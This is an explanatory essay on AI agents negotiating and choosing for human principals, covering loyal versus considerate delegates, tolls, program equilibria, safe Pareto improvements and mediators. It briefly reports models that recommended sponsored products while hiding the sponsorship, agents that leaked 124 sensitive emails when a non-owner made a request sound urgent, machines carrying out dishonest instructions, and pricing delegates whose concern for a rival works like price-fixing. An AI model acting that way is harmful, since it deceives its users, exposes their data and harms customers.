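Suppose travel time on road A is proportional to traffic and is one hour with 1,000 drivers. Regardless of traffic, road B takes an hour and road C takes an hour and a half. Of 1,600 drivers, 1,400 can use A or B, and the other 200 can use A or C. If all the apps are loyal, 1,000 drivers use A, including the 200 who can't use B, and 600 use B, so every trip takes an hour.

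Now the 200 get apps that count everyone equally. These apps treat A as taking two hours, so they send their drivers to C. Road A briefly speeds up, and 200 loyal drivers move there from B until A takes an hour again. The considerate drivers spend an extra half hour on the road, and nobody else saves any time.

The apps made this mistake because they assumed other drivers would stay where they were. An app that predicted their response would have kept its driver on A. Hill and Brown study when caring drivers are guaranteed to reduce congestion in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. Outside such cases, a delegate needs to predict how others will respond as well as care about them, and the LLM agents in the two-road experiments were bad at this.

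### Who would choose a caring delegate?

Even where caring delegates improve the combined outcome, a principal may prefer a loyal one. If only Ana's delegate cares enough to hold just one appointment slot, the total wait falls, but Ana waits 5 days instead of 4. Choosing between a caring and a loyal delegate is the same game as choosing between one slot and several, so Ana and Ben both choose loyal delegates.

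The same problem arises in bargaining. In the earlier case where Ana would accept 400 euros for her bicycle, her loyal delegate made a final offer of 800. A delegate that gives Ben's gain weight β would ask for

(1600 − 1200β)/(2 − β)

At a weight of one half, it asks for about 667 euros. More deals go through, and efficiency rises from 75% to 89%:

| Ana's delegate | Asking price | Ana's average gain | Ben's average gain | Total |
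|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 800 | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| Half weight on Ben | 667 | 119 | 119 | 237 |
| Full weight on Ben | 400 | 0 | 267 | 267 |

With half weight, Ana gives up about 15 euros and Ben gains about 52. If people were sellers as often as buyers, and all delegates cared this much, each person would average 119 euros per meeting instead of 100. But each person would do even better if their own delegate was loyal and everyone else's cared. A developer could remove that option by giving every user a caring delegate, but only as long as users couldn't switch to a competitor that sells loyal ones.

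A delegate that cares about the other side could benefit its principal if others treat it better in return. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people exchanged messages with LLM agents and then played cooperation games with them. The agents had a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as people cooperate with one another, but less often with the selfish and cooperative agents. The fair agents occasionally broke a promise to cooperate, as people do, but still established cooperation as the norm. These results give a principal a reason to prefer a fair delegate to one whose concern for the other side is unconditional.

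Concern can also do harm if it covers only some of the people affected. Suppose the two competing shops from the earlier example use pricing delegates that value the other shop's profit as much as their own but give no weight to customers. The margin then rises from 11 euros to 16.50, each shop's daily sales fall from 22 items to 16.5 on average, and its profit rises from 242 euros to 272. This is the same effect as a price-fixing agreement. A developer that wants its agents to be considerate has to decide whether "the other side" means the other agent's principal or everyone the deal affects.

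### What people ask for when they instruct a machine

These examples assume that people want their delegates to be selfish. Several experiments suggest that people are more cooperative when they give instructions in advance than when they act for themselves. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch report in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019) that people programmed autonomous vehicles to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves. They attribute this to programming making short-term selfish rewards less noticeable. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work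 had found people more selfish when they acted through human intermediaries.

The same researchers had found a similar effect in bargaining. In the four studies in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), people made fairer decisions when they negotiated or divided money through an agent than when they did so directly.

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested groups of six. Each player started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it. Some participants played the game themselves, some chose one of five ready-made agents, and others set the rules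 for their own agent.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 67% of 12 |
| Agents that people chose | 87% of 15 |
| Agents that people customised | 88% of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 69% of 16 |

The difference is in the same direction as in the earlier findings, but there were few groups. If delegation had no effect, a gap at least this large between the human groups and the two kinds of agent groups would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. Only 8% of the customised agents never contributed. The most common designs contributed 2 every round or made up for the others' low contributions.

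These choices don't necessarily show concern for others. If all the players paid their fair share of 20, each kept the other 20, whereas if nobody paid, each would have kept only 4 on average. A loyal delegate that expected the other five players to pay their share would have paid too. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents worked as commitments, because a player who has instructed an agent can't stop paying halfway through out of anger or fear that others won't pay. Most participants still said they would rather play themselves next time. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that this may be because delegation left some group members with much more than others.

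In a larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80 and the risk of losing everything was 50%, so paying a fair share and paying nothing gave the same expected earnings. People who programmed an agent still had it contribute more often than people who played themselves, but only 42 of 71 groups with agents reached the target in the first game, compared with 37 of 44 groups without them.

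The difference came from groups that could choose among five amounts in each round. About half of the groups with agents succeeded, compared with 91% of the groups without them. When groups had only three amounts to choose from, success rates did not differ significantly, although groups with agents contributed more. Some groups with agents overshot the target and others fell short, because nobody could correct an agent during the game. After failing a first game, people who used agents raised their contributions in a second one, while groups without agents tended to contribute even less.

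Current LLM delegates could avoid this problem because they can detect a shortfall and respond to it. But a delegate that can revise its plan can also stop contributing, so its plan is less useful as a commitment.

Other studies give less reason for optimism. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three experiments in which people who designed negotiating or trading agents made them more selfish than people who bargain directly. People in the same market can also give their agents different instructions, as they did in Project Deal.

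The way people give instructions matters too. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks that rewarded cheating. The study's preprint reports that people asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a broad goal or train it with examples instead of telling it what to do. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

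This is a problem for LLM delegates, because people usually give them a goal such as "get me the best price". The agents in the contribution games followed explicit rules, so people had to decide in advance how much to contribute. A broad goal lets them avoid that decision, so the more cooperative behaviour in the earlier experiments may not carry over to someone who types one line into a shopping assistant.

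### The case for undivided loyalty

Even if delegates that also cared about the other side would increase the parties' total gain, a principal may have a right to a loyal one. American law already imposes such a duty on lawyers, brokers and other human agents. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, summarise the rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard reference work. An agent must act solely for its principal, keep the principal's information confidential and take no secret profit. It may serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent. On this view, a delegate that secretly gives the other side's gain half weight betrays its principal.

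Part of the argument for this rule is that a principal can't easily check why a delegate accepted a lower price. If the delegate may give weight to others, its developer could favour a business partner and call it consideration for the other side. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in commercial recommendations, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A duty to act only for the principal would at least make such conduct a clear breach.

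A caring delegate may also be easier to exploit. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails with sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner made a request sound urgent. If a delegate gives weight to the other side's needs, the other side has a reason to exaggerate them, as both patients did when the clinic asked how urgent their cases were. If Ben claimed that he would lose his job without a bicycle, a caring delegate would have to judge whether that was true, while a loyal one could ignore it.

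However, the law limits what a loyal human agent may do for the principal, without requiring the agent to pursue anyone else's interests. Agents remain personally liable to third parties for fraud and misrepresentation, even when they act within their authority. For example, a broker can refuse to reveal the seller's lowest price but can't invent a rival bidder. Cheong and colleagues doubt that this system can simply extend to AI agents, because an AI agent has no assets or reputation to lose, and its conduct is hard to trace to the developer, the user or someone in between.

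The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes a similar distinction. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests.

An honest delegate of this kind could still lose many good deals, because it can shade its offers without lying. Ana's delegate, for example, can ask for 800 euros without saying anything false.

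Honesty is more useful when a deal has several terms. In the earlier rental example, the delegates can agree on an early move for extra money if each can believe what the other says about its principal's priorities. If the tenant's delegate might be inventing a preference to trade away later, the landlord's delegate has good reason to ignore that preference. A loyal delegate may therefore serve its principal better if the other side knows the delegate cannot lie.

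## Can rules and agreements recover the loss while delegates stay loyal?

A loyal delegate does whatever is best for its principal under the current rules, so new rules can change its choices without changing whom it serves. Some remedies need an authority that can impose charges or bans, while others need only an agreement between the principals.

### A toll for the delay each driver causes

On Pigou's two roads, the planner puts half the drivers on the congestible road. Each of them adds half an hour in total to the others' trips, so a toll equal to this harm is worth half an hour. With this toll, when a share *x* of the drivers use the congestible road, a loyal app compares *x* + 1/2 hours there with one hour on the other road. It therefore stops sending drivers to the congestible road once half of them are on it. The average trip falls from 60 minutes to 45, which eliminates the whole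 loss.

If an hour is worth 12 euros to every driver, the toll is 6 euros. Drivers who pay it save 30 minutes, worth exactly 6 euros, so no driver is better off until someone returns the money. The revenue averages 3 euros per driver, the value of the 15 minutes each driver saves on average. A company that owned the road and wanted the most revenue would set the same toll and keep the entire gain.

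The toll-setter needs to know how delays rise with traffic, how long the other road takes and what an hour is worth to drivers, but not where anyone is going. With a toll worth *t* hours, the average trip takes 1 − *t* + *t*² hours, so moderate errors do limited harm. If an hour is really worth 24 euros, the 6-euro toll counts as only 15 minutes, and the average trip takes just under 49 minutes, which still removes three quarters of the loss. Errors do more harm when delays rise steeply with traffic. If the congestible road takes *x*¹⁰ hours, the right toll is worth about 55 minutes, and a toll worth 30 minutes leaves the average trip at 32 minutes instead of 17.

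The clinic could set the charge using a rougher estimate of the harm. Holding several slots shortens one patient's wait by a day and lengthens the other's by three, so a charge equal to the harm would be equivalent to three days of waiting. But any charge equivalent to more than one day would stop both delegates from holding several slots.

Similar charges for AI agents already exist. *The Coasean Singularity?* describes how Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, lets site owners charge agents for crawling their pages. In the simulated market where agents flooded providers with requests, a price also recovered most of the lost welfare.

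Tolls address externalities but not agents' mistakes. On the two identical roads where LLM commuters crowded together, the split a planner would choose was already an equilibrium. The toll for that split would be the same on both roads, so it would give no agent a reason to switch. Charging Ana's and Ben's delegates for shading their offers would require knowing Ana's and Ben's limits.

### Delegates that cooperate only with a copy

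Ana and Ben wouldn't need a toll if each delegate could read the other's instructions before booking. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it chooses. At the clinic, both patients could submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, hold one slot. Otherwise, hold several.*

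If both do so, each waits 2 days. If Ana submits anything else, Ben's program holds several slots and she waits at least 4 days. Neither gains by changing only their own program, so the pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*. It removes the whole loss even though Ana and Ben meet only once and neither delegate cares about the other patient.

McAfee described such a program in 1984 and Howard in 1988, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). The note calls this approach brittle because both sides must submit exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs would defect against each other if one was written in C++ and the other in Python.

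A more robust program runs the other program instead of comparing texts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a version that cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after about 20 steps on average one of them cooperates outright, and all the earlier ones copy it. This works even when the other program's code is hard to interpret, so it suits LLMs better. With three players, however, each simulation starts almost two more, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

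Reading an LLM delegate's prompt is not enough to know what the delegate will do, because the same prompt can produce different choices and the provider can replace the underlying model. The prompt also fails as a commitment if the principal can change it after the other side has read it.

A market could instead rely on recognisable types of delegate. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, uses the example of a divorcing couple who each choose a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's type, each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with a tough one or none, whatever the other spouse does. An AI provider could sell flexible delegates. Unlike delegates that always care about the other side,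 they would not put their principals at a disadvantage against a tough opponent.

Such commitments must depend on the other side's instructions, not on its final choice. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each promise to undercut any competitor by 50 dollars, and no pair of prices can satisfy both promises.

### Almost any outcome can become stable

The same method can enforce outcomes far worse than the planner's. Tennenholtz defines a party's *threat point* as the lowest payoff the others can force on it. He proves that program equilibria can produce any outcome the parties could reach by choosing independently, as long as each party gets at least its threat point.

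Ana and Ben can each guarantee a wait of no more than 4 days by holding several slots. All of these agreements are therefore equilibria if each program holds several slots whenever the other program is different:

| What identical programs do | Ana's wait | Ben's wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold one slot | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ana's holds one, Ben's holds several two times out of three | 4 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
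| Both hold several | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Ana has no reason to leave the second agreement because she would still wait at least 4 days if she did. Commitments therefore reduce the price of stability from 2 to 1, but the price of anarchy stays at 2.

Agreements can also create equilibria that are worse for the principals than any they had before. In the earlier example with two firms that choose quantities, each firm with a loyal delegate earned 1/9. Suppose both firms submit a program that produces 1/2 if the other program is identical and 1 otherwise. The price then falls to cost and neither firm earns anything. If one firm changed its program, its rival would produce 1, so the firm still couldn't make a profit. Customers would gain from this agreement, but other agreements would hurt them. Kalai and colleagues note that when every seller promises to match any lower price, charging the monopoly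 price becomes each seller's best choice.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the result. If two players know each other's payoffs, commitments can produce any average payoffs they could reach together, including by a shared lottery, provided each gets at least their threat point.

In the working paper's example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, but if both enter, each earns 1. A firm that stays out earns nothing. If the firms randomise separately, the best equal result is an average of about 2.78 each, because sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does. If a shared lottery picks which firm enters, each earns 5 on average.

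The firms can run the lottery without a third party. Each program submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the programs add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is below 1/2, the first firm enters. Otherwise, the second does. As long as one firm's number is truly random, the other can't influence the result. If one firm declines to commit, the other enters, so the firm that declines earns at most 1.

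Both firms must name the same lottery in advance, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge takes substantial coordination. A platform could help by publishing standard instructions for principals to adopt, much as it could recommend an equilibrium.

Commitments address conflicts of interest, but private information can still prevent good deals. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that players who commit after learning their private facts can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting those facts. The 84% ceiling on Ana and Ben's bicycle deals therefore still applies. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes commitments to reveal private facts if the other side does the same, and gives conditions under which these commitments lead to efficient results. To use one in the bicycle deal, a delegate would have to be able to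 prove its principal's true limit.

### Better instructions without a forecast

Principals may also fail to agree because each expects to win without an agreement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to delegates' instructions that leave no principal worse off, regardless of how the delegates would otherwise have played.

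In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a delegate who decides whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to raise an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first:

| | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia yields, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia yields, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
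| **Aliceland yields, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland demands, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each delegate raises an army, since that is better whatever the other country does. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a war and each loses 3.

The countries can avoid this by forbidding their delegates to raise an army. Each also tells its delegate to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were worth −3, although it is really worth 1. The delegates now face exactly the same four scores as in the top left corner of the table:

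| | Bobbesia's delegate demands | Bobbesia's delegate yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland's delegate demands** | Scored −3, −3 but really worth 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland's delegate yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the delegates would have gone to war, they now clash harmlessly, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. If one delegate would have yielded, it still yields and the payoffs don't change. The countries don't need to agree on how likely a war was.

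Suppose that without the new instructions, the delegates would have played the only equilibrium in which both behave alike, each demanding the desert with probability 1/4. They would have gone to war with probability 1/16, and each country's expected payoff would have been 0.75. With the new instructions, each country's expected payoff is 1, and the two together always get 2, the highest total possible.

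The false score of −3 matters because, if the delegates used the true value of 1, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. A country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert outright, for a payoff of 2, would be worse off. These delegates aren't strictly loyal, but their principals chose the false score out of self-interest, as a form of strategic delegation that benefits both sides.

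The result depends on two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the opponent does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the scores. The instructions must also be public and binding, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could raise an army against an unarmed opponent.

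The second assumption is doubtful for LLMs. In the server experiment, changing only the layout of the status report changed how often one model chose each server. An LLM might also treat a war and a clash between two leaders differently, even if its instructions scored both at −3. Principals could test their delegates on both versions before relying on them.

Ana and Ben could use the same idea for the tough mandates that sometimes prevent a deal. Suppose they let their delegates choose between a flexible mandate and one that demands 120 of the 180 euros of surplus. If both choose the tough one, the sale still goes ahead at 810 euros, but each delegate scores it as no deal. So both would still be tough one time in nine, and each principal would then gain 90 euros instead of nothing. Each principal's expected gain would rise from 80 to 90 euros, and efficiency from 89% to 100%.

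Some principals can't or won't give their delegates false scores. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses payments instead. The players first choose symbolic moves, and a binding agreement then turns each pair of symbols into real actions and payments.

In their version of the game of Chicken, each driver either dares or swerves. A crash costs each driver 9, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5 and the other 1, and two who swerve get 3 each. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first 8 and the second nothing, so the second driver would never do it voluntarily. But 8 is more than the two drivers get together in any other outcome. By agreeing on when the second driver concedes and how much the first pays in return, they can move every payoff exactly halfway towards 5:

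| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves by the same proportion, so the drivers' incentives don't change, but no outcome is worse for either of them. The agreement still has to include some crashes so that daring remains dangerous. When both drivers choose the symbol for daring, a lottery makes them crash in 5 cases out of 12.

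Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the symbols they choose. Safe improvements then exist for almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, payments between the players made improvements more common and larger.

Safe Pareto improvements reduce the loss from failed coordination and clashing demands, but they are safe only for the principals who take part. If two sellers used one to avoid a price war, their customers would pay more. Greater transparency also carries a risk for the principals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that when delegates can read each other's code, aggressive commitments may become more credible and therefore more attractive.

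### Mediators with and without authority

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that someone should mediate when people choose which AI agents to deploy, not just when the agents interact. They treat this choice as a game of its own. In their example, two parties who negotiate a contract can each use an expensive model or a cheap one. The second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Each cell gives the first party's payoff, then the second's:

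| | First: expensive | First: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Second: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Second: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Second: expensive with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Second: cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first party always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool. They therefore get 3.90 each, although both would get more if they both used expensive models and no tool.

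A mediator with enough authority could ban the tool. Both parties would then use the cheap model, and their total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. But the second party's payoff would fall from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would reject the ban if it could. The first party would gain 0.72 and could pay the second 0.10 to accept. Without a payment, copy-only programs couldn't enforce the use of cheap models by both parties, because the second party can always guarantee itself 3.90. They could enforce the outcome in which both use expensive models, for a total of 8.14.

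Mediators can also influence choices by promising payments. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents must use the same communication format. If both use ordinary language, the parties get 5 and 3, and if both use a structured format, they get 3 and 5. If the formats differ, each party loses 2. When nothing settles which format to use, the parties may randomise, and their combined average payoff is then 1.83 instead of the 8 they would get by matching formats.

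Suppose the mediator promises the first party a bonus of 6 if it chooses ordinary language and the second doesn't. Ordinary language is then always best for the first party, so the second chooses it too, and the mediator never has to pay. The parties still have to believe the promise, and the mediator has to decide which side gets its preferred format.

A mediator without money or authority can toss a coin and recommend the same format to both parties. Each follows the recommendation because it would lose 2 from a mismatch, and each gets 4 on average. In the server experiment, a mediator could have told each agent which server to use, and the group would have completed eight jobs instead of about six. Recommendations can prevent losses from poor coordination if the agents follow them, but not losses like Ana and Ben's.

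A mediator can also choose what information to give each party. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe a platform that knows what users want and sends each developer a slightly different recommendation. The recommendations match users' preferences on average, but the agents remain diverse. Ezaki and colleagues got a similar result by warning only some of their simulated commuters. A platform could also exploit this power for profit, and developers who see only their own messages might not notice.

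Ana and Ben could use a mediator that books for any patient who signs up. If both sign up, it holds one slot for each and they each wait 2 days. If only one signs up, it holds several slots for that patient. Anyone who stays out waits at least 4 days, so both have a reason to join, though they are free to refuse. The mediator only needs a list of who has signed up, so the delegates don't need to read each other's code. With 20 patients, the mediator would have to hold extra slots for 19 people to punish one who refused, which would hurt all of them.

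Mediators that match people may not need punishments. *The Coasean Singularity?* suggests that AI agents could make *deferred acceptance* practical in many more markets. Customers first apply to their favourite provider, and each provider provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best. Those it rejects apply to their next choice, and this repeats until no rejected customer has anywhere left to apply. No customer and provider would then both prefer each other to their assigned partners, so no pair has a reason to bypass the mediator. The customers' delegates also can't gain by lying about their preferences. People find it tiring to rank hundreds of options, but an agent could do it for them.

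Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss two main objections to mediation. The first is that markets may correct themselves, in which case intervention could discourage innovation or cause new problems. The second is that mediation can take an advantage away from one party or hurt outsiders, such as the company that makes the banned tool. They propose research into when mediation is necessary, and suggest that mediators could be required to leave every party at least as well off. In the contract example, this requirement would rule out banning the tool without compensation.

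### Could cheap bargaining replace the rules?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people will settle externalities among themselves if bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a firm saves 10 euros by stopping its van outside a café, but this costs the café 30 euros. The café could pay the firm 20 euros to stop elsewhere, and both would gain 10. If arranging this took 25 euros' worth of staff time, neither would bother, but two AI agents might do it for a few cents.

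*The Coasean Singularity?* lists externalities between agents among the reasons markets may remain inefficient. Despite its title, it doesn't claim that agents will settle all externalities by bargaining.

Easy bargaining doesn't remove the problem of hidden limits. The café doesn't know how much the firm saves by stopping there, and the firm's loyal delegate has a reason to exaggerate. This problem can become much worse in large groups. Suppose a navigation company would stop sending traffic down a residential street for 30 euros per household. Quiet is equally likely to be worth 20 or 60 euros to each household, and only the household knows which.

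With two households, the company wants 60 euros. They could agree to pay unless both report a value of 20. If both report 60, each pays 30. If only one does, it pays 40 and the other pays 20. A household that values quiet at 60 gains 25 euros on average if it is honest. If it claims 20, it gains 40 euros when the other household reports 60 and nothing otherwise, an average of 20. It therefore does better by being honest, and every worthwhile deal goes through.

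With 100 households, the company wants 3,000 euros, and the households together value quiet at about 4,000. But a single household's report now almost never decides whether the deal happens, so its delegate can claim a value of 20 and still expect to get the quiet street. The agreement can't charge a household that claims 20 more than 20 euros, because households that really value quiet at 20 would refuse. Every delegate therefore claims 20, the offers add up to only 2,000 euros and the deal fails. Mailath and Postlewaite proved more generally in 1990 that, under broad conditions, the chance that a voluntary agreement pays for a shared benefit shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

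More talking wouldn't help these households, even if their agents could hold all 4,950 one-to-one conversations within seconds. A city government could charge every household 30 euros, but the households that value quiet at 20 euros would each lose 10. It would also need the power to make them pay, which bargaining was supposed to make unnecessary.

Easier bargaining can also cause congestion. *The Coasean Singularity?* points out that an agent can hold many negotiations at once and start them long in advance, such as bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Every offer takes some of the other side's attention, and employers already receive large numbers of job applications written with AI.

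Once the café pays one firm to keep its van away, other firms could threaten to park there just to get paid. *The Coasean Singularity?* warns that a single party can also create many fake identities, so the café might pay the same firm several times. To prevent this, someone would have to verify who each agent represents and whether its principal has a van.
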